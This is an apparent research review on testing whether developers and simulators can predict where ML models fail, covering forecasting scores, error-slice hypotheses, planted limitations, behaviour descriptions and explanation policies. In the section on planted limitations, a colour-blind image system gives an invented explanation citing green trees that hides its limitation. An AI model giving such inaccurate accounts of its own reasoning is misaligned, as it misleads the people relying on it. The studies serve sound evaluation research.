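If a description improves a simulator's predictions, and the gain remains under the controls above, the description carries usable information. If the predictions don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the simulator may have failed to use information that was there. The result is stronger evidence that the information is missing when several strong simulators fail in the same way.

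Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activations, one of which listed labelled autoencoder features. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions, and the results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it almost never included a causal link between them. For a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, a language model judging the output found an explicit link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. If a description mentions parameter names and a number range, the names may have caused the model's mistake, or the model might have made it anyway. The automated test found this gap across more than a thousand questions, and testing that many with engineers would have been very expensive.

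Even when a simulator succeeds in a well-controlled test, that does not show that an engineer would draw the same conclusion. A simulator might identify a gap in a SHAP chart that a person would fill with a guess. An engineer may also have information the simulator lacks, such as how a colleague filled in missing ages. None of the comparisons with people directly tested whether simulators fill gaps with the same assumptions as people do.

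Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulators to narrow down the options before a pilot with people. The pilot should compare people's answers with the simulator's question by question, since the two can have similar average scores and still disagree on many questions. If engineers and a simulator each get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right but make their mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 40. The most informative questions to give the engineers are probably those where the description changed the simulator's answer.

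## How can one test whether a developer knows where a model will fail?

In the three main tests, a developer estimates the model's chance of success on each task, names a group of inputs on which the model does badly, or looks for a limitation that researchers have planted. All three require knowing when the model is right, whereas a simulatability test requires only the model's outputs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) distinguishes a model's error boundary from its decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different outputs. As in the earlier loan example, a developer can know exactly where the decision boundary lies and still not know which decisions are wrong.

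### Which error boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn error boundaries by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk play a game, with 25 workers in each version. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button.

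The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right, accepting earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents, so accepting makes money on average only when *p* is above 0.8.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more money on small blue ones. The worker took about 45 rounds to start consistently overriding Marvin on small circles of any colour. Bansal and colleagues call the belief about small red circles overfitted, because it covers too few of Marvin's errors. A worker who distrusted Marvin on all small objects would have an overgeneralised belief.

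Simple error boundaries were usually easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares or small circles". Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. But adding conditions to a single rule raised scores, which the paper attributes to the errors becoming more specific. The paper counts a rule with more conditions as less simple, so its advice to build models with simple error boundaries seems to apply mainly to the number of separate rules.

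Consistent boundaries were also easier to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 70%, 85% or all of the objects that fitted the rule, and never about the others, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, only about half of the workers made the best choice, and they hardly improved.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. For an object outside the rule, accepting now earned an average of only 1 cent (20 × 0.85 − 16) instead of 4, so a worker who kept accepting lost very little. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to filter out spam. This may have removed some honest workers who never learned the boundary, so the study probably overstates how easily people learn it.

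The participants were lay people playing an abstract game, whereas a developer usually knows something about the task. But a developer may also be unable to see some of the inputs that determine a real model's errors, which makes the errors look random. The boundary can also move when the model is updated. Earlier work by the same group found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make people and the model perform worse as a team, if the new model fails where people had learned to trust the old one. A developer who passed a test on the previous version should therefore take it again on the new one.

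### Asking for a probability of success

In the first test, the developer reads a task and estimates the probability that the model will get it right. The developer has to make this estimate before seeing the model's answer, because spotting a mistake is a different skill from predicting one. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for trained predictors, some of which are given the model's answer and some only the prompt.

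The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the model succeeded and 0 means it failed. Lower scores are better. Here is an example with five tasks:

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
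| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.302 |

Three of the five forecasts were on the right side of 0.5, but the developer would have done better by forecasting 0.5 every time, which always scores 0.25. More than half of the total error comes from the confident forecast on task 5.

The score is bad partly because the developer was overconfident, expecting 78% of the tasks to succeed when only 60% did. Lowering every forecast by 0.18 would fix this but improve the score only to 0.270. The other problem is that the forecasts do not separate successes from failures. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, the developer scores 2.5 out of 6, or 0.42.

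Five tasks are far too few to judge anyone. If the model had succeeded on task 5, the Brier score would have been 0.142 instead of 0.302.

How much each of the two problems matters depends on the decision. Under Marvin's payoffs, a developer who accepted the model's answer whenever the forecast was at least 0.8 would accept it on tasks 1, 2 and 5 and lose 8 cents. If every forecast were 0.18 lower, none would reach 0.8, so the developer would accept no answers and avoid the loss.

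In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their own chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. All were overconfident, though most separated the tasks they could solve from the others better than chance. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in a series, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5's profits rose as it saw its own results, because it accepted fewer tasks. Its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separated successes from failures, did not improve. A developer could similarly get better at deciding when to use a model by becoming more cautious, without learning which tasks it fails. A test should therefore report overconfidence and AUROC separately.

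### What happened when people forecast GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) turned this test into an online game. Players saw 28 tasks, such as naming the capital of France or choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe, and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 would succeed at each.

The game scores players by log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. According to Carlini's results page, players' average loss was worse than this on 26 of the 28 tasks. The exceptions were the capital of France (0.12) and integration by parts (0.56). The average loss was 2.22 for the tic-tac-toe move and 1.40 across all 28 tasks. A player who gave the true outcome a probability of about 25% every time would also have a loss of 1.40.

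The typical player may have done better than these averages suggest. Log-loss penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer much more than the Brier score does, and a player who gives 99.9% to the wrong outcome gets a loss of 6.9. If one player in five did this on a task, those players alone would raise the average loss to about 1.4. The tasks also probably weren't typical of everyday use, since Carlini asks readers to submit questions that reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses.

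The players chose to visit the website, and some were probably developers, but the results don't separate developers from other players. Carlini also warns that the game covers GPT-4 as it was at launch and that newer models probably behave very differently. The game is now useful mainly as a format that a team could copy with its own tasks and the model it uses.

### Naming a group of inputs

In the second test, the developer states a general belief about where the model fails, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", and the tester checks it against the model's accuracy on photos of stop signs in snow. This test is needed because a probability for each task doesn't reveal the developer's general beliefs about the model's failures.

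*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) used this test to evaluate tools that sort a model's errors into groups. The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had worked in such a field. The model detected objects in everyday photos, and the study covered five types of object, which were airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 photos and, for each group, described where the model seemed to do badly, which produced 180 hypotheses.

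For each hypothesis, the researchers looked for up to 40 photos that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them:

gap = accuracy on all photos of the object − accuracy on photos that match the description

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They could find enough photos to check 136 of the 180:

| How the photos were chosen | Correct hypotheses |
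|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot (a grouping tool) | 49% |
| Domino (a grouping tool) | 73% |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. A company that acted on a wrong one might spend months collecting snowy photos for a model that already handles snow well.

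Descriptions that fitted the photos well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos from a grouping tool matched the participant's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a model finds 70% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind fences. In 200 photos of giraffes behind fences, it would miss 60, and a tool could easily show 20 of those misses together. "Giraffes behind fences" would describe all 20, even though fences don't make the model more likely to miss a giraffe.

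People also drew different conclusions from the same photos. Three participants described each group, and all three descriptions matched for only 25% of the groups that the tools produced. For 30%, all three were different. The photos underspecified the problem, much as examples of an internal feature can underspecify its label.

The researchers drew the test photos from the same collection that the tools had searched, so some of the photos that suggested a hypothesis may also have helped to confirm it. A developer who runs this test should use photos that the tool has never processed.

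The test also measures only whether the groups a developer names are real weaknesses. A developer who names one obvious weakness and misses ten others would get a perfect score. It would help to report what share of the model's errors fall into the named groups, and to ask the developer for forecasts on individual inputs. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring whether people can use known failure patterns to anticipate when a language model is likely to be wrong. In its user study, this score detected a benefit from teaching people the patterns, while the joint accuracy of the person and the model did not.

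### Planting a limitation

Both tests above depend on finding where the model fails, which is slow and often incomplete. In the third test, researchers create the failure themselves, so they know the right answer in advance. The experiment using census data with ages set to 38 was a test of this kind.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, introduced a simpler limitation. They gave systems that answer questions about images a greyscale version of each picture, while participants saw it in colour. They tested whether participants would realise that the system couldn't see colours. The 160 participants were native English speakers recruited through the site Prolific. Half saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations.

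In one example, a system was asked what season a photo showed. It answered "summer" for the colour photo but "fall" for the greyscale version, explaining the second answer by saying that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no information about the trees' colour, so it had presumably guessed. An explanation like this hides the limitation, because someone who sees green trees and reads the word "green" will naturally assume that the system detected the colour too.

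Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, and how well it understood the scene. These are the average ratings for greyscale images, all of which led to wrong answers:

| Images | Explanation shown | Colours | Other three abilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | No | 1.77 | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Computer-generated shapes | Yes | 2.10 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
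| Real photos | No | 1.72 | 1.91 | 0.19 |
| Real photos | Yes | 2.31 | 2.40 | 0.09 |

Explanations raised the ratings for every ability, including the one for colours, which the system could not see. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent without helping people find its limitation. That holds for the real photos, but for the computer-generated shapes, the difference between the rating for colours and the ratings for other abilities roughly doubled, so explanations may have helped people locate the problem there.

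Every participant saw a mixture of systems, with colour and greyscale images in the same session, and rated each answer separately. Nobody could watch one colour-blind system fail repeatedly, as a developer would. A version for developers could let each person work with a single system for an hour, then ask them to forecast how well it will answer questions that depend on colour and questions that don't. Developers who have found the limitation should give much lower forecasts for the questions that depend on colour.

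A planted limitation is also usually simpler than a natural one. People who find that a system is colour-blind may still miss a weakness that appears only with certain combinations of inputs, such as Marvin's with small circles.

### Generalising from a few answers

Developers rarely see more than a tiny fraction of a model's possible answers, so they form most of their beliefs about its failures by generalising. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this process as a "human generalisation function", which maps a question and the model's answer to a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

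One study measured how people predict a language model's performance, using online participants from Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The study collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, and logic puzzles.

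For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that a small language model could learn from the responses. It predicted whether an estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. The language model also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

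These generalisations work reasonably well for people, whose abilities tend to go together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants in the same survey were good at judging whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at judging this for language models. For example, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football team, then got another player's position wrong in an almost identical problem.

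A more capable model can therefore lead to worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Someone who correctly understands the first model will use it only for arithmetic and always get right answers. But someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of the answers will be wrong.

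The paper reports this in real models. It compared eight models by how well each model's answers would match people's expectations, giving more weight to wrong answers as the stakes rose. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for someone who would use a model when more than 50% sure it would answer correctly, but the worst (0.379) for someone who would require 99%. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best score at 99% (0.392).

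That reversal is small. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people would give both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The difference of a point or two comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could account for some of it. The beliefs were also predictions from the small language model, because participants never learned which model they were judging.

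The finding that people were too optimistic about questions the models got wrong looks more reliable than the ranking. Both findings concern models from 2023 and lay people who had seen a single answer. Rambachan suggests in the MIT article that people may improve with more experience of language models, and developers have much more of that experience than most people.

### Forecasts of models from 2025 and 2026

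People have done fairly well at forecasting the overall scores of newer models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey of 421 people who predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. About 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual score |
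|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters overestimated model performance on software issues and underestimated it on cybersecurity. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. The group had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

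But an accurate forecast of a benchmark score does not show which tasks a model will fail. Suppose someone knows that a model will solve 80.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and gives every task a probability of 0.809. Their Brier score will be 0.155, which looks far better than the 0.25 they would get by giving every task a probability of 0.5, even though they cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones. Using the median forecast of 0.88 instead would raise the score only to 0.160. So when a model usually succeeds, a developer's score should be compared with that of someone who knows only the average success rate.

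Forecasts of how recent models will do on individual tasks are much rarer. The closest evidence is on whether models fail at the tasks people consider difficult. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models and human experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as easier and more feasible. The models' own ratings predicted their accuracy less well. The experts were not forecasting any model's success, but their ratings would have been a useful starting point for such a forecast.

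In software, human judgements of difficulty are sometimes badly wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) studied coding agents on 500 tasks and found some that looked easy but that no agent solved. These tasks needed only a small fix, but finding it required an understanding of how the whole program fitted together. The length of an agent's run was also an ambiguous warning sign, because whether longer runs were associated with failure or success depended on whether the researchers controlled for the agent or for the difficulty of the task.

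*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests frontier models on tasks that people consider simple, because models that solve very hard problems can still fail at these. It repeats tasks and varies their wording to see whether a model lacks an ability or uses it inconsistently. The same precaution is useful when testing a developer's forecasts. If a model solves a task on 6 runs out of 10, the best possible forecast is 0.6, and a single run will make that forecast look too high or too low.

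### Statistical predictors of success

Developers' predictions can also be compared with a computer's forecasts of whether a model will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each question demanded. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

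Predictors trained on these ratings were better at forecasting success on individual questions than predictors that worked directly from the text, especially on new kinds of task. Developers could also read a model's profile and make their own forecasts from it. The study's models are now old, so anyone using the method would need to measure current ones.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that features of the correct fix, the code repository and the written request could predict how often coding agents succeeded. Developers would not have all of this information for an unsolved issue, because they would not yet know the correct fix.

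A high score from such a predictor can be misleading, as *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, and everything else is luck. Someone who can only tell easy issues from hard ones will get an AUROC of 0.90 across all runs. But they can't tell which of two attempts at the same issue is more likely to succeed, so their AUROC on such pairs will be 0.50. The paper finds that real failure predictors for coding agents behave much like this, and mostly predict issue difficulty and model ability.

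The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the issue is hard, a person should take over. If the model is weak, the developer should switch to a stronger one, and if the run was unlucky, the developer should try again. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) therefore uses 147,002 recorded runs to measure prediction across tasks separately from prediction within one task. A test of developers could separate the two as well by including several runs of each task.

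It is unclear whether developers or statistical predictors are better, because the studies used different tasks and scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual forecasters in a large tournament, which covered AI and other topics, beat members of the public but not simple algorithms. This is a reason to expect that even a basic predictor will be hard for developers to beat.

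In a fair comparison, both would get the same new tasks and the same information about the model's past results. The comparison should also include a forecast based only on how often other models solve each task. A developer who cannot beat that forecast may know which tasks are hard for AI in general, but hasn't shown that they know where this model fails.

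## Which changes to a description lead to more accurate beliefs?

The best-supported change is to tell readers when a description can't show what they're asking about, and then give them a description that can. Warnings about where a model fails have helped in some tasks. Neither exact formal rules nor policies requiring clear explanations have helped much on their own.

It is hard to rank these changes more precisely because the studies measured different things:

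| Change | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a chart cannot show | 316 online participants, mostly lay people | Whether readers knew what they could conclude from the chart |
| Write exact formal rules | 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods | Whether readers could tell if a robot that obeyed the rules would always win a game |
| Say where the model fails | 225 online workers | How accurately people made decisions with the model's help |
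| Require better descriptions | 194 graduate students, most with experience in data science or software | Whether the students' explanations followed a policy and suited their audience |

The graduate students were the closest to working developers, but they wrote descriptions instead of reading them.

### Saying what a chart cannot show

In interviews, Xuan and colleagues found that extra charts didn't correct lay readers' beliefs. They then built a chatbot that first corrects how people read the current chart. It uses written notes about each type of chart that explain the chart's purpose, how the method works and which conclusions the chart can't support.

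Suppose someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most. The chatbot explains that the curve shows the effect of changing a feature, not its contribution to the current score. It then shows a SHAP chart and explains why that chart can answer the question.

The researchers tested this online with 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person studied either SHAP or ICE charts for two credit-card applicants. One group saw the charts with a brief note on what they show. A second group also had a chatbot that only explained the charts' limits, and a third had the full chatbot. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

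Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. The charts contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Chart alone | Limits explained | Limits explained, then a suitable second chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
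| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The SHAP totals do not quite match the separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, those figures give an average of 44.3% for the group with only the chart and 71.6% for the group with the full chatbot. The groups rank in the same order either way.

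The second chart made almost no difference on the answerable SHAP questions, as expected, because both chatbots worked the same way when the first chart contained the answer. On the unanswerable questions, it added 16 percentage points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a chart that answers the question helps people understand why the first one does not.

People with the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, by about 13 points for both types of chart, so the chatbot had not just taught them to choose "cannot tell". This check matters because someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would score 60% overall, which is better than the ICE group that only learned about the limits.

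The experiment has several other limitations:

- People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Some of their improvement may come from the extra time and practice.
- No group received a second chart without an explanation of the limits, so the experiment can't show that people need both.
- The test covered the same kinds of mistake that the researchers had found in their interviews and written into the chatbot's notes. The chatbot might help less with mistakes that nobody has anticipated.
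- The test came straight after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the gaps. Still, these are large improvements.

The results do not show that a fixed list of warnings would work as well. The group with the chart alone had a note about what the chart communicates but still missed most of the gaps. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. The chatbot avoided this problem by waiting for a question. About 78% of the questions people asked it were ones their chart could not answer, so it could often point out a relevant limit.

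People who learned only about the limits of SHAP charts rated the charts as less detailed than people who saw the same charts without a chatbot did. The full chatbot removed this difference. A team that judges its descriptions by reader satisfaction might therefore drop a warning that makes readers more accurate.

### Writing exact formal rules

Another approach is to describe a system's behaviour in a formal language, in which every statement has exactly one meaning, so that the reader has no gaps to fill. Many researchers have claimed that people find such statements easy to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people.

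The three researchers, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran their own test with a simulated game of capture the flag. A robot had to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by stationary opponents. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a language for describing what must happen and when. For example, F[0,20](at flag) means the robot must be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps. Replacing F with G would mean it must be there at every one of those steps.

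The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a set of rules. For each one, they had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would always win, whether it could still lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

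Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing, and the format made no detectable difference. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every set would have scored about 50%, above the participants' average. According to MIT News (2023), each set was equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text.

A made-up example shows why the task is difficult even though the rules leave nothing out:

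1. Be at the flag at some point in steps 0 to 20.
2. Be at home at step 30.
3. Stay at least two squares away from every opponent during steps 0 to 20.

The third rule expires at step 20, so the robot could obey all the rules and still lose by walking into an opponent at step 25. The rules fully determine the answer to "Will it always win?", so they are not underspecified for that question. But the reader still has to find the losing path, and it is easy to imagine a winning one instead. If the robot can stay put or move in one of four directions at each of 30 steps, there are 5³⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about 10²¹, which is too many to check one by one.

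Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The errors fit this explanation, since most answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win and most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss. With a complete description, readers don't have to guess at missing facts, but they still have to work out what the facts imply.

This may also explain why exact notation looked more promising for labels on internal features. To succeed in that study, AI experts only had to write a phrase that fit the label and one that did not, without having to check every phrase the label allowed.

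Experience with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. This is a small group, and experts in formal methods do not normally check rules by hand. Even so, developers should be wary of taking familiarity with the notation as evidence that they understand the behaviour.

In a follow-up experiment reported in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make readers think harder. They recruited 55 people, again mostly members of the public, and asked only whether the robot would always win. Two of the three groups had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won before they could approve a set of rules. To reject the rules, they had to draw one path that obeyed them and lost.

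These groups took about twice as long as the group that drew nothing but were only slightly more accurate (66% and 67%, compared with 62%; guessing would give 50%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The exercise may have failed because it asked people who thought the rules were safe for more examples of success. Among people who got no feedback on their paths, those who wrongly approved a set of rules were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed them than those who correctly rejected a set. They evidently understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had not found a way to lose while doing so. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

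Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases and show them to the reader. This seems sensible, since engineers already use software to prove whether a system described by formal rules can fail. A developer would probably learn more from seeing one losing path than from rereading the rules, but neither study tested this.

### Saying where the model fails

A description can also help people use a model without explaining how it works. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested behaviour descriptions, their term for statements of how a model performs on a particular group of inputs, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

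One study recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some workers had no help, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control its mistakes. Each worker judged 30 items:

| Items | AI accuracy | Behaviour description | Example from the bird task |
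|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | None | Any of the ten species |
| 5 | 40% | Shown beside each item | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 | 20% | Shown beside each item | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Workers who saw descriptions were more accurate than those with no AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people scored about 90% without help. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any task than that of workers who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

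Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways in which the descriptions raised accuracy, one of which was by helping people correct the AI's mistakes. The clearest example is the woodpeckers. Workers who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse than those who had no AI, and the warning prevented this.

The other is that people relied more on the AI for the 20 items without a warning, where it was nearly always right. This makes sense because people who know where a model fails have less reason to doubt it elsewhere. But workers without descriptions also benefited from the AI on those items, so the evidence that the descriptions had an additional effect is weaker than the paper suggests.

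People can fail to use a description even when it is correct and relevant, as the hotel review results show. Each answer was either "truthful" or "deceptive", so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted every AI answer would get 22 of the 30 reviews right (73%), while someone who reversed the answer whenever a description appeared would get 26 right (87%). Yet workers with descriptions averaged less than 73%, and they did no better than the other groups on the reviews with warnings.

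Cabrera and colleagues think the workers did not know whether to override the AI. The descriptions contained the information they needed, but the workers had to turn an accuracy figure into a decision. A description such as "The opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this" would have saved them that step. The paper recommends simple descriptions that are easy to act on and cover only common or serious failures.

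The workers also saw each warning beside the item it applied to, an advantage that developers often lack. A developer who reads "the model does badly on short reviews" in a document has to remember it and recognise when it applies, which can be difficult. When Stringham and colleagues taught people a language model's failure patterns, those people got better at anticipating failures on questions from 10 subjects but worse on questions from 4. The researchers suggest that some patterns were harder than others to apply to particular questions.

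Better decisions are also only indirect evidence of better beliefs. Cabrera and colleagues did not ask workers to predict when the AI would fail, and the descriptions did not significantly change how much workers said they trusted it. To find out whether readers have learned when the AI fails, a developer should ask them to predict its errors on new items shown without the warnings.

### Requiring better descriptions

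If good descriptions help, an organisation might try to require them. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested such a requirement in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, with 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Of students on the course, 63% had worked, interned or done research as data scientists, and 51% as software engineers. They had also had several hours of teaching on explanation methods.

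The students had to explain a device that uses photos of the eye to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. They wrote a general explanation of the device and an explanation of one patient's result. The researchers focused on the general explanations for nurses and the individual ones for patients.

In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. Each version was either one sentence long or had a detailed list of requirements, and it included one of two purposes (helping people work with AI or preserving people's dignity) or none. The students assessed their own compliance, and the policy did not affect their grades. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they did not follow it.

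The wording of the policy made little difference. Grading increased compliance with almost every requirement, but compliance often remained too low. Even when graded, only 20% of the students stated which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy asked for text that someone with eight years of schooling could read. Only four explanations met this requirement, and no student met it in both of their explanations.

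Nahar and colleagues found four common problems:

| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it | 7% of individual and 12% of general explanations | A chart crediting the result to "image_embedding_973" |
| The reader would need to know machine learning | 88% of explanations | A "confusion matrix" in a guide for nurses |
| The patient would need to know medicine | 22% of individual explanations | "Neovascularization" with no definition |
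| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of explanations | A diagnosis with no advice on what to do next |

Only the last problem became less common when the policy counted towards grades, mostly in the general explanations. Students had to think about more than the model to meet the requirements on limitations and reporting harm, even if they only wanted the marks.

Some of these problems wouldn't matter to a developer, since a machine-learning engineer knows what a confusion matrix is. But nearly half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye with no indication of what the highlights meant, which readers of any background would need to know. The students seem to have assumed that their readers knew what they did. One of the better explanations included the diagnosis in plain words, a warning that it could lead to blindness, and an instruction to see a specialist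 urgently.

The researchers judged the explanations, and no nurse or patient read them during the experiments. The study therefore shows that the explanations would probably have failed their intended readers, but not which false beliefs those readers would have formed. The comparison between experiments is also imperfect because the second took place in a different semester and its instructions named the audiences, while students in the first had to choose their own.

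The students were poor judges of their own work, and many said they had met requirements they had plainly missed. Nahar and colleagues recommend that writers test their explanations on the intended readers and revise them, though they did not try this in their experiments.

### A procedure for writing a description

These findings suggest a procedure for writing and checking a description. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but most of its steps draw on evidence from the studies above. Suppose a developer wants to share a SHAP chart for one loan applicant with the rest of the team. The chart shows a contribution of −10 for income.

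**1. Writers can list the questions that readers will ask.** Collecting these from a few readers is better than guessing. In the chatbot experiment, most of what people wanted to know was outside the scope of their chart. For SHAP charts, the most common out-of-scope question was what an applicant should change.

**2. Mark the questions that the description leaves open.** One way to check a question is to look for two models that fit the description but give different answers to it. Both of the earlier income models are consistent with −10, but a higher income raises the score in one and lowers it in the other.

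| Reader's question | Can the chart answer it? | What the writer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Which features affected this score most? | Yes | Nothing |
| Would a higher income raise the score? | No | An ICE curve for income |
| Does income affect other applicants in the same way? | No | A plot of income's contribution for every applicant |
| Is the model likely to be wrong about this applicant? | No | The error rate for similar applicants |

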